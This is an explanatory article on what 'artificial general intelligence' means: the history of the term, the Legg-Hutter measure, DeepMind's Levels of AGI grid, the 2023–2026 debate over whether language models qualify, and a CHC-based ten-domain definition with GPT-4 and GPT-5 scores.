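# Claims of artificial general intelligence: what the term means and how general systems differ from capable chatbots

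## What the term means and where it came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that can match people across most mental tasks, though researchers and companies do not agree on the exact definition. A chess engine can beat the world champion but can only play chess. A scripted chatbot, such as one on a bank's help page, looks for keywords in a customer's message and returns a reply that a programmer wrote in advance, or a stock apology if the programmer did not foresee the request. A large language model like those behind ChatGPT also holds a conversation, but the same program can write computer code and translate a contract from Portuguese. Of the three, only the language model is a serious candidate for the label "general", even though the chess engine outperforms people at chess by a margin that early language models did not reach on any task.

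Researchers call the chess engine *narrow AI*, meaning a system that is competent at one task or a small family of tasks. Goertzel (2007), an AI researcher who did much to spread the term AGI, believed he got "narrow AI" from the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. A narrow system may be the best in the world at what it does, because *generality* (the range of different tasks a system can handle) is separate from *performance level* (how well it does each one, usually stated against a comparison group of people). Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, an article of September 2026, gives the pocket calculator as an example of superhuman performance with almost no generality, and describes the first language models as general but barely articulate. The second example is more open to dispute than the first, because whether those early models were general depends on the definition.

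### Terms that people confuse with AGI

*Human-level AI* is the older phrase. John McCarthy and Nils Nilsson, two prominent early AI researchers, wrote about it before the term AGI existed. The two terms overlap heavily, and many writers treat them as one. But "human-level" compares a system's ability with people's, while "general" refers to the range of things it can do, and people may not be a very good standard for that range. In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel argue that human intelligence is "not all that general" because much of it serves tasks that mattered in human evolution, such as seeing, moving and dealing with other people. For example, most people estimate probabilities badly in the abstract but much better when the same problem is framed as a familiar social situation. On this view, a machine could be more general than a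 person, or equally general with quite different strengths.

*Strong AI* has two senses. The philosopher John Searle introduced the phrase in 1980 for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind and understands things. This thesis has little to do with how many tasks the computer can perform. One of Searle's own targets was a very narrow program from the 1970s that answered questions about short stories, and some people still attributed understanding to it. Kurzweil later used "strong AI" for roughly what others call AGI, so readers have to work out whether a writer is using the phrase to describe what a computer can do or to claim that it has a mind.

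*Superintelligence* means a machine far more able than people across most or all mental tasks. The early AGI researchers expected it to follow AGI, because they saw no reason for machines to stop at the human level, but they kept the two ideas apart, which many people no longer do. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that people who say "AGI" now often mean superintelligence, or else are asking whether the machine is conscious. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an essay on the Marine Corps University's website, equates superintelligence with AGI in its definition, then explains AGI as "strong AI" in the next sentence. Someone who treats AGI and superintelligence as the same will deny that a machine is AGI if it only equals an ordinary adult.

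*Transformative AI* is defined by its consequences and covers any AI that changes society on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. A collection of narrow systems might together do that without any general system. A general system might also change little, at least for a while, if running it cost more than employing the people it replaced.

### How the term arose

The field of artificial intelligence officially began in 1956, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence*, and its founders wanted to build general thinking machines. The name of one early program, the General Problem Solver, reflected that aim. The program broke a goal into smaller and smaller subgoals until a simple rule of thumb could handle each one. It could solve puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs. Pennachin and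 Goertzel object that such puzzles were not really general problems and that the program did no learning. They also criticize Cyc, a project started in the mid-1980s to write all of human common sense into formal logic by hand. In their view, it produced a useful database but drifted away from its original aim.

Wang (2007) writes in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction that he still updates, that mainstream AI turned to domain-specific problems and special-purpose solutions in the 1970s and 1980s, partly because the general problem had proved so hard. The idea of AGI is therefore older than the term. According to Wang, many AGI researchers see AGI as the original AI, with "general" added to distinguish it from the task-specific work that had taken over the label.

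The earliest known use of the full phrase comes from outside this community. In 1997 Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, wrote *Nanotechnology and International Security* for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. He feared that self-replicating factories and automated military production would set off an arms race too fast for anyone to control, and he needed a term for the kind of AI that could run such production without people. He defined advanced artificial general intelligence as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that are usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. His examples were running a mine or a factory, flying an aeroplane, analysing intelligence and planning a battle. He added that such systems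 need not be "conscious" or have any other competence that their work does not require.

Under Gubrud's definition, a machine qualifies if it can take a person's place in the mine and the cockpit, whatever is or isn't going on inside it. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Google DeepMind, credits Gubrud with the first use of the term but quotes his definition without the words "industrial or military". The shortened version is easy to take for a general statement about human thought, although Gubrud's sentence is about jobs.

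Gubrud's paper had little influence on what followed. A few years later, Goertzel and his colleague Cassio Pennachin were putting together a book of chapters by researchers who still wanted to build general systems. Its working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too provocative because narrow AI is real too, so he emailed friends for ideas. Shane Legg, who had previously worked for him and did not know of Gubrud's paper, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel (2011), in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, recalls that he did not love it but liked the alternatives less. He and Pennachin disliked "strong AI" because Searle had used it to mean something else, and because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed an odd name for the chess computer Deep Blue. The new phrase also echoed the *g* factor, or general intelligence, which psychologists use to explain why people who do well on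 one kind of mental test tend to do well on others.

Legg could have suggested the term in either 2001 or 2002. Burnell and colleagues, who include Legg, give 2001, while Goertzel remembers "2002 or so". Wang says work on the book started in 2001. Goertzel also says the book was published in 2005, but he seems to be misremembering. His preface to the next volume, *Advances in Artificial General Intelligence* (IOS Press, 2007), written much closer to the event, says that the first book appeared in 2006 and that most of its material dated from 2002 and 2003. Many citations give 2007 because that is the first book's copyright year.

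In the opening chapter of the book that made the term known, Pennachin and Goertzel define AGI as a program that can solve many kinds of complex problem across different fields and that directs itself. Such a program would have its own "thoughts, worries, feelings", along with its own strengths, weaknesses and leanings. Gubrud, by contrast, had explicitly said that consciousness was not required. A system that ran a factory flawlessly but felt nothing would meet Gubrud's definition but, read literally, would not meet Pennachin and Goertzel's. People can use the term without choosing between the two definitions, which is a large part of the problem with it.

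The community formed after the book. Goertzel and Bruce Klein, a futurist who mainly wanted to defeat ageing and hoped AGI would help, organised a workshop in Bethesda, just outside Washington. The computer-science bibliography dblp lists it under *AGI 2006* and dates it to 20 and 21 May 2006. Wang puts attendance at around 40 researchers. In *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (Muehlhauser 2013), Goertzel said the event showed him how many AI researchers were working on general systems but keeping quiet about it for fear of their reputations. He also said that one of his main goals was to make it easier to raise money and recruit collaborators for his own projects. The first full conference took place at the University of Memphis in 2008, and there has been one every year since. A journal followed in 2009.

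This group used "general" to signal their opposition to task-specific research. Most AI researchers assumed that solving subproblems one at a time would add up to the whole. Pennachin and Goertzel thought this less true than commonly believed, because the best way to build one mental function in isolation is often not the best way to build it as part of an integrated system. In a 2007 introduction that Wang quotes, he and Goertzel wrote that an AGI must have the potential to solve any kind of problem, "given proper experience", but need not already be able to do so. Their *Introduction* to a later collection describes intelligence as a general-purpose capability that includes the ability to generalise to fundamentally new areas.

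Goertzel told Muehlhauser that earlier discussions of human-level AI had tended to tie the goal to a particular method, such as formal logic. He wanted the conferences open to every approach, with only the goal in common. This was a sensible way to build a community, and it worked, but Wang acknowledges that the participants did not agree on the goal either. Some wanted to copy the structure of the brain, some to reproduce human behaviour, and some to find a mathematical principle of rational action that would cover human thinking as only one case. The term spread beyond this small group with plenty of enthusiasm but without an agreed test.

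Companies then adopted the term. Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010 with general intelligence as its aim, and OpenAI, founded in 2015, made AGI its stated mission, with a charter that defines it by economically valuable work. Within a decade or so, AGI went from a term that could damage a researcher's career to one that, in Musser's account, drove trillions of dollars of investment. In September 2026, OpenAI suggested that its GPT-6 Astra model might be AGI. Public usage has meanwhile narrowed, and Wang complains that the media and large companies have led many people to treat "AGI" and "large language model" as synonyms.

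### Language models, prompts, personas and benchmarks

A *large language model* is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, that developers have trained to predict text. During training, the network receives a stretch of writing and assigns a probability to every possible next *token*, which is a word or a piece of one. The training procedure then adjusts the values slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. To write something, the finished model predicts the next token from the text so far, picks a likely one, adds it to the end, and repeats the process.

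According to Musser, Agüera y Arcas argues that predicting text is a special task because doing it well requires a good deal of knowledge about the world as well as grammar. On this view, the model is less narrow than a chess engine, though both have one task and one score. Developers usually train the network further so that it follows instructions and can use tools such as a calculator or a search engine.

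A *prompt* is the text a model receives as input when someone uses it. It includes the user's question and, in most commercial products, instructions from the operator that the user never sees. The network continues from this text, so a different prompt can change the output a great deal even though the network's stored values stay the same.

One common use of this is to create a *persona*, a named character with a described manner and background, for a dialogue system (any program that converses in ordinary language) to speak as. If an operator writes that the assistant is Marta, a retired ferry captain with a dry sense of humour who dislikes small talk, a model that was explaining tax forms will start explaining them as Marta. Deleting those lines removes the persona and leaves the network exactly as it was before. Developers can also build a persona in more deeply by training on sample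 dialogues. Programmers were writing personas into scripted chatbots long before language models existed.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. For example, it might consist of 500 mathematics problems with known answers, scored by the share a system gets right. A high score may reflect memory if the problems were in the training text, so Burnell and colleagues recommend private test questions that no developer has seen. They also want researchers to give people the same tasks under the same conditions, because a score of 70% means little without a human score to compare it with. Wang cautions that claims about a system's abilities often rest on a single demonstration rather than on success across most cases.

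A benchmark only bears on AGI once somebody has decided what AGI is, and the answers now in use fall into four kinds:

- Definitions by breadth count a system as more general the wider the range of tasks it can handle, and state separately how well it does them.
- Definitions by human mental abilities require a system to match people in each of the faculties that psychologists distinguish, such as memory, attention and reasoning.
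- Definitions by learning efficiency disregard the stock of skills a system already has and measure how much experience it needs to acquire a new one, compared with a person.
- Definitions by paid work require a system to do most of the jobs, or most of the valuable tasks, for which employers now pay people.

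## Breadth and level of ability: are dialogue systems narrow?

People don't use AGI to mean a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, or an early language model, which was broad but weak. Anyone who defines the term by breadth therefore also has to decide how well the machine must perform and how many weak spots it may have. Researchers have tried to settle this with a formula that combines breadth and level in one number, and with a grid that rates them separately.

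### A single number for intelligence

Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI, worked out the formula with the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) collects definitions from psychologists and condenses them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." It then defines each part of the sentence mathematically. At each step, an *agent* (a person, a program, or anything else that acts) chooses an action, and the *environment* returns an observation and a numerical reward between 0 and 1. In one example, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, sees the result, and wins a dollar for a correct guess. Always guessing one head works well with fair coins, but a smarter player notices when the coins are biased and changes the guess.

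The measure adds up an agent's success over every such environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(μ,π), summed over all μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent. Formally it is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the probability of each possible next action.
- μ (mu) is one environment, such as the coin game or chess. It is a rule too, and gives the probability of each observation and reward.
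- E is the set of all environments whose rules a computer program could specify and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(μ,π) is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed reference computer. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a very short program can print it.
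- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the total. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Σ means "add these up", and Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

The environments need weights because E is infinite, and infinitely many environments can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. For example, most people who see the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 expect 10 next, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

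Suppose only three environments existed and two agents, a chess engine and a simple program that learns by trial and error, had the following results. The values are invented.

| Environment | K(μ) | Weight | V, chess engine | V, simple learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A game that pays the agent for doing the opposite of what it did last time | 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| The two-coin game | 4 | 1/16 | 0 | 0.2 |
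| Chess | 8 | 1/256 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The learner scores 0.6/4 + 0.2/16 + 0.1/256, or about 0.163, while the chess engine scores 1/256, or about 0.004. By this measure, the learner is roughly forty times as intelligent, even though it is very bad at chess. Legg and Hutter similarly rank the real chess computer Deep Blue below a crude program that just keeps a table of which actions have worked well. They point out that Garry Kasparov would still be a strong player if the rules of chess changed, while Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it.

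This result depends heavily on the weights. If the three environments counted equally, the chess engine would win by 1.0 to 0.9. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for weighting them. The scores also depend on the choice of reference computer. On a machine with the rules of chess built in, chess might take 1 bit to describe and the other two games 3 and 5 bits. The engine would then score 0.5 and the learner about 0.13. Legg and Hutter answer that one general-purpose computer can always imitate another using a fixed number of extra bits, which is small for any reasonable machine. But Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, concede that no machine is the natural choice and that the choice can significantly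 change the results for agents of limited ability.

Nobody can calculate Υ for a real system, because nobody can calculate K, the length of the shortest program that describes an environment. Proving that a program is the shortest requires showing that every shorter one fails to produce the description. Some of those programs run forever, and no general procedure can always determine which ones (this is the halting problem), so a shorter program that is still running might still produce the description. Legg and Hutter accept this, since they were offering a definition and expected any practical test to be an approximation.

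Legg and Veness built such an approximation. They generated environments by writing random programs, bit by bit, in a tiny programming language. Short programs are more likely to turn up by chance than long ones, so simple environments appear more often without anyone having to compute the weights. Legg and Veness discarded any program that needed more than 1,000 steps to respond to an action, which removed those that never stop, and kept about 90%. The agent's score was its average reward over the sample. The method works, but because the language is so simple, the test consists largely of small abstract puzzles, like those in some IQ tests. A high score is therefore little evidence that an agent can hold a conversation or do a job.

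A more basic problem with using the formula to define AGI is that it sets no score at which an agent counts as one. Legg and Hutter do not know whether people would score well, since much of the human brain is specialised for information from the human senses. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* objects to ranking minds on a single scale, because systems can have such different strengths and weaknesses that any single ranking involves arbitrary choices. The chess engine is a small example, since whether it wins or loses depends on the choice of reference machine.

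### The Levels of AGI grid

Legg and other Google DeepMind researchers also tried the other approach. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) puts performance and generality on separate axes. The rows of its grid are performance levels. One column is for narrow systems, which handle a clearly limited task or set of tasks, and the other is for general systems, which handle a wide range of mental tasks, including learning new skills.

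| Level | Standard of comparison | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | none | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a 1971 program with hand-written rules | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
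| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4, Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo | None |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None; such a system would be a superintelligence |

The percentiles refer only to people who have the relevant skill. A system that writes English is competent if it does so at least as well as the median literate, fluent adult, which is a much higher standard than the median of everyone alive. A general system is rated at a given level if it reaches that level on most mental tasks, and it may do far better on a few. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that the leading chatbots wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level but were only Emerging at most tasks, including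 mathematics and getting facts right. They therefore rated the chatbots "Emerging AGI". The label is awkward because a company can use it to describe its product as a kind of AGI, even though Morris and colleagues thought that "Competent AGI", which no public system had reached, came closest to what most earlier writers meant by the term.

Some disagreements about AGI are about which level of the grid a system must reach to count. Morris and colleagues place Legg's own early definition (a machine that can do the mental tasks people can typically do) at Competent. They place OpenAI's definition, which is based on economically valuable work, two levels higher, at Exceptional. People who hold these definitions can therefore agree on every fact about a system and still disagree on whether it is AGI.

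The grid is less useful for deciding hard cases. An *operational definition* specifies how to measure whether a term applies, and the grid supplies only part of one. Morris and colleagues do not list the tasks, and they hesitate to say what share of them a system must pass, beyond expecting it to be very high but probably short of 100%. They would rule a system out by finding tasks that people can typically do and it cannot. Applied strictly, this rule would exclude almost any system, but they accept that at some point the remaining failures are too unusual to matter in practice.

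A separate scale covers autonomy, meaning how much of the work people hand over. At level 0 a person does everything. At levels 1 to 4 the AI serves successively as a tool, a consultant, a collaborator, and an expert that leads while people give guidance. At level 5 it is a fully autonomous agent. Greater ability makes the higher levels possible, but people can still choose a lower one. A system can also be autonomous without being general. A car that drove itself everywhere without supervision would reach the top of the car industry's automation scale, but Morris and colleagues would still call it narrow because it only drives.

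### The argument that language models are already general

The best-known case for calling chatbots AGI dates from the same year. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, an essay for *Noema* magazine, compared the models of 2023 to ENIAC, the 1945 machine that historians now regard as the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was slow and unreliable, but its successors improved on a generality it already had. Blaise Agüera y Arcas is the Google vice president quoted in the previous section, and Peter Norvig is a computer scientist at Stanford. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

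1. What separates AGI from earlier AI is generality. Freedom from error is a different matter, and a machine with no flaws at all would be a superintelligence.
2. A system is narrow if it performs only tasks that its engineers foresaw and trained it for, even if there are many of them.
3. Language models are general in their topics, their tasks, the languages they use and the kinds of input they accept. They can also pick up a task from a description or a few examples in the prompt, so they do things that nobody planned.
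4. They perform competently at nearly any information task that a person can do, provided that one can state and answer it in words and score the result.
5. Performance on good tests is enough. How a system works inside, and whether it is conscious, do not affect its measured competence.

They conclude that these models have general intelligence in the everyday sense of the two words, and so are AGI. The writer Robin Sloan, whom Willison (2026) quotes, made a similar case in January 2026. He wrote that every landmark model from the Perceptron to AlphaFold was built for a particular purpose, and that language models were the first to go beyond theirs.

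Agüera y Arcas later argued that training on text should have this effect because language is an "AGI-complete" task. He borrows the idea of completeness from computer science, where a problem is complete for a class of problems if a method for solving it would also solve all the others. If a document describes a bridge in detail and ends with the words "the greatest load it can safely carry is", a system has to do the engineering to predict the next few words reliably. People can pose almost any intellectual problem as an unfinished text, so a perfect predictor of text would need to be able to solve almost any such problem.

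This is right about perfect predictors, but no actual model predicts perfectly. A model can become much better at predicting text by learning grammar, style and common phrases, and still get the bridge wrong. The argument does answer people who dismiss the approach as "just" prediction, because it shows that nothing in the training task limits a model to narrow skills. But finding out how far any given model has got takes testing. Agüera y Arcas would probably not accept this gap between predicting and being intelligent. According to an introduction to an interview with him by MIT's Poggio Lab, he holds that intelligence *is* prediction, whatever the predictor is made of. People who don't share that view will still need test results to judge how intelligent a model is.

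When the essay appeared, its weakest premise was that the models were competent. Morris and colleagues agreed that generality was crucial but replied that a model's breadth does not yet count if its code or mathematics is not reliably correct. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, published a rebuttal within about a week, *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (Marcus, 2023). He argued that the systems still lacked planning and models of the world that they maintain over time.

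By 2026, defenders of the claim had much better results to cite. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the mental tasks that a person can do. They sort the evidence into three tiers, which Erika Johnson of UC San Diego, where some of them work, summarises: the first is basic literacy and adequate conversation, the second includes gold medals at academic olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the third is revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They think the best language models have reached the first two tiers, and that requiring the third is unfair because few people reach it either. A critic who relied only on the mistakes models made in 2023 would therefore need a new argument. Three of the remaining objections concern how the models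 learn and what they produce, and they apply to different premises.

### Data, creativity and memory

Joscha Bach, a cognitive scientist, objects to the quantity of data and computing power behind these systems. A child learns to speak from far less language than a model's training set contains. Perhaps the model's wide range of skills reflects the size of that set more than an ability to handle unfamiliar tasks. This casts doubt on the claim that language models do things nobody trained them for, because it is hard to find a task that is new to a model when its training set is large enough.

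Chen and colleagues reply that learning efficiency and intelligence are separate. The philosopher Elisa Freschi, commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, quotes their argument that a chess master who needed ten years to reach that standard plays as well as one who needed a single year. She is unpersuaded because she thinks the disparity with children is so large that the child must be recognising patterns in a way the model isn't. The chess comparison works less well for generality than for a skill the system already has, because generality is largely about skills it will need later. A master who needed ten years to learn each new game would do badly in a tournament of newly invented games. Once trained, however, a language model can often pick up a small new task from three or four examples in a prompt. Bach's point is decisive only for someone who defines intelligence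 by how efficiently a system learns, as the AI researcher François Chollet does.

Goertzel's objection is about creativity. He thinks that language models mostly rework what people have already written, and his own account of general intelligence includes generalising to fundamentally new areas. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig partly avoid this objection by limiting their claim to tasks whose results can be scored, which leaves out much of what people call creative. It is unclear how much creativity a general system needs. Nearly everyone would fail if the standard were founding a new branch of mathematics, but most adults would pass if it were solving a problem at work that the manual doesn't cover.

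Evidence on the higher standard has been changing fast. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in *Nature* to Chen and colleagues, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus dismiss the proofs that language models had found for some open problems. They cite mathematicians such as Terence Tao, who think the models found these proofs by quickly searching and recombining known techniques, and they note that some of the problems had stayed open through neglect rather than difficulty. That was a reasonable reading of a few isolated results in early 2026, but it becomes harder to defend as the results grow in number and importance. Much good human mathematics also combines known techniques in new ways.

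The third objection is that a language model does not learn from its own experience over the long term. What it picks up from a prompt affects only the text produced from that prompt, because the network's stored values do not change after training. If an accountant spends an afternoon teaching a model her firm's odd way of recording travel costs, the model will not have that information in a new conversation the next day. Product designers partly solve this by saving notes and inserting them into later prompts, but the model has to process those notes again each time, and a prompt can hold only so much.

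The lack of lasting memory is the strongest objection to calling these models general. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig rely heavily on the models' ability to learn from prompts, and Morris and colleagues require a general system to be able to learn new skills. The Legg–Hutter measure also penalises forgetting, because an agent can use its entire history and will miss some rewards if it forgets the early events they depend on. Defenders can fairly reply that memory is not intelligence. David Duffy, another commenter on Daily Nous, compares language models to patients with conditions such as Korsakoff's syndrome, who cannot form lasting new memories, and says that such deficits would not show that a person lacked general intelligence. Still, such a patient could not do most jobs or learn a new trade. Anyone who calls the model general should specify that they mean what it can do within a session.

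### Whether behaviour is enough

Other critics of the *Nature* comment reject the premise that performance is enough to show general intelligence. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, writing on Daily Nous, uses an old thought experiment in which a look-up table stores a reply to every possible input. The table could pass any test conducted by keyboard, but nobody would call it intelligent. He grants that the table might have to be larger than the visible universe, but says this is irrelevant to the principle. Quattrociocchi and colleagues make a similar point with an experiment. When people and language models rated the reliability of news sources, their final ratings often agreed. But where the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models often gave a firm answer.

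Maudlin's example works against someone who infers a mind from behaviour, but not so well against someone who uses "AGI" for what a machine can do, as Gubrud did when he coined the phrase. A table that could run the factory would have that ability whether or not it had a mind. The news experiment is more useful as evidence about performance, because overconfidence is a measurable failure.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also accuse Chen and colleagues of lowering the standard for AGI. They say the term originally meant robust, flexible competence, and that only in recent years have others redefined it by benchmark scores or economically useful work. But the earliest known definition, Gubrud's of 1997, was about industrial and military jobs. They also cite Legg and Hutter in support of the original standard, although Legg and Hutter judge an agent purely by its results and place no limits on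 its inner workings. Maudlin's table, if it could exist, would score extremely well by this standard. Legg and Hutter do support the three critics in demanding a wide range of environments. The critics have a reasonable point here, because a set of exams is a narrow sample of the situations that people cope with.

The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) makes a different complaint, that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". Agüera y Arcas and Norvig do this openly, appealing to the everyday meanings of the words. By that standard, their conclusion was defensible in 2023 and is more so now. But "AGI" has become a technical term with several stricter meanings, and a reader who hears that AGI has arrived may take it to mean a machine that can replace most office workers.

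### Three kinds of dialogue system

The term "chatbot" covers programs that differ considerably in breadth and level of ability. Scripted chatbots, language models playing a persona and models that act through tools can all hold a conversation, and a user may not notice the difference in the first few exchanges.

Scripted chatbots, such as ELIZA, the 1960s program that imitated a therapist, are narrow in the ordinary sense because they can handle only the requests their programmers foresaw. They can seem broader because a script can produce some reply to anything. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig describe how the chatbot Mitsuku sometimes fooled human judges by abruptly changing the subject and reusing a coherent passage of text. The number of subjects on which a program can produce a sentence is therefore a poor guide to the number of tasks it can do. A scripted chatbot is like a very small version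 of Maudlin's table, and it fails quickly because a table large enough to succeed would have to be enormous. Older voice assistants, such as the Siri and Alexa of 2023, could do many more things, but Morris and colleagues still classify them as narrow.

A language model playing a persona is narrow only in how its operator uses it. The model playing Marta, the retired ferry captain from the previous section, can correct a computer program or explain a tax form as well as it can without the persona. If an operator instructs it to talk only about ferries, it will turn down the tax question even though it is able to answer it. Morris and colleagues recommend judging a system by its potential rather than by how it has been deployed, and on that basis the model counts as general, at whatever level its performance supports. The persona doesn't raise that level, but it can limit what users get, which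 may reasonably matter more to someone choosing a product.

Some developers connect the model to software that lets it search the web, run code, send messages or operate other programs. The program around the model that supplies its inputs, memory and tools is called its *harness*. Tools can raise the performance level, since a model that makes mistakes in long multiplication can use a calculator. They also widen the range of tasks, because the model can take actions as well as answer questions. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig quote an example from the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman, in which a system tries to make a million dollars online by researching what sells, designing a product, negotiating with a manufacturer by email and adjusting the design after customer feedback, whereas a scripted chatbot could handle only the sales chat.

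Systems of this last kind are the least narrow, and people argue mostly about their independence. Will Conner, another Daily Nous commenter, suggests that general intelligence requires forming new goals in new situations. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that even coding agents typically start work only when a user gives them a task, but reply that the Oracle of Delphi, if its answers were accurate, would be intelligent even though it spoke only when asked. On the DeepMind scales, this is a question of autonomy and doesn't affect which column a system belongs in. The remaining narrowness is more practical. A model that can read an office's email but can't access its accounts cannot do the bookkeeping, even if it knows how, and it will have to relearn the next day whatever the harness doesn't save.

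## AGI as matching the human range of mental abilities

Applying the DeepMind grid requires choosing which mental tasks to test, and Morris and colleagues left that choice open. Psychologists have spent more than a century working out which abilities intelligence tests should measure, and two groups of AI researchers have used that work to define or measure AGI. The earlier paper, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025), defines AGI as a machine that at least equals the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. Versatility and proficiency correspond roughly to the grid's generality and performance, but this definition comes with a list of abilities and a score out of 100. The paper's more than thirty authors include Gary Marcus, who had rejected the claim that the chatbots of 2023 were AGI.

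### Ten abilities taken from intelligence testing

The list comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. Its evidence comes from giving many different tests to many people and seeing which scores go together. For example, someone who can repeat a long string of digits can usually repeat a long string of words too, but may be poor at rotating shapes in the mind. Researchers use a statistical method called factor analysis to look for a small number of underlying abilities that would explain such patterns. The theory groups dozens of narrow abilities, such as visual scanning, into broad ones, such as visual processing, and places general intelligence, the *g* factor, above them all.

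Most major intelligence tests that psychologists give to individuals now follow this theory, explicitly or implicitly. Hendrycks and colleagues call it the best-supported model of human intelligence, though they refer readers to its critics. They adapted the theory into ten domains worth 10 points each, and a system that earns all 100 points counts as AGI. They left out physical skills because they wanted to measure the mind rather than the quality of a system's sensors or limbs.

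| Domain | Examples of what the tests require | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Defining a positive externality; knowing what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Finding the typing errors in a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Working out an unfamiliar rule; planning a trip | 0 | 7 |
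| Working memory | Reversing a short list; answering questions about a long film just seen | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling a story two days later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing uses for a pencil in a minute; not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Spotting what is missing from a picture; drawing a diagram | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing a talk; repeating a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
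| Speed | Reading quickly; reacting to a signal | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Some of the tests closely copy ones that psychologists use. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, a person sees a grid of patterns with one missing and chooses the piece that completes it. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote two private sets of these puzzles, so that no model could have been trained on them, and they present each set both as pictures and as verbal descriptions. In each format, a system scores 0 points if it does worse than the median person, 1 point if it falls between the 50th and 90th percentiles, and 2 points above that. GPT-5 scored 2 of the 4 possible points.

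In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the test-taker sorts cards by an unstated rule, such as matching by colour, and learns only whether each choice was right. The rule then changes without warning. A system earns a point if it makes fewer than 15 errors in total, and GPT-5 did not earn it.

The memory tests needed more adaptation. Answering questions about a story that is still in the prompt only shows that a language model can use text it has been given. So the evaluator gives the system a new 3,000-word story, lets it go through 48 hours' worth of other experiences, and then asks about the plot in a fresh session with outside tools such as web search switched off. Other tests use the same delay for a phone number, a face and its name, or a cipher the system has been taught. Neither model earned any points on these tests.

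Many of the other tests are ordinary AI benchmarks or school exams with a pass mark. To earn a point for chemistry, for instance, a system needs the top grade in the Advanced Placement exam that American secondary-school pupils take. Anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time, because Hendrycks and colleagues do not tie the definition to a fixed set of questions. This makes it harder for a company to train its model on the answers, but two careful graders may arrive at different totals.

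The scores are also out of date. In August 2026, the project's web page presenting the definition still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The page therefore does not help readers check the prediction Hendrycks and colleagues made in October 2025 that no system was likely to reach 100 within a year.

### Do human tests measure the same thing in a machine?

Decades of test results show that a person who does well at Raven's pattern puzzles will probably do well at many other mental tasks. This connection may not hold for a machine, which could be excellent at the puzzles and poor at everything they predict in people.

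Hendrycks and colleagues accept this. They treat Raven's puzzles as a direct measure of one kind of abstract reasoning, not as a guide to a system's overall intelligence. They give reasoning the same 10 points as every other domain because they don't know which abilities matter most in machines. They also recommend rephrasing questions to check that a system has not just memorised the answers.

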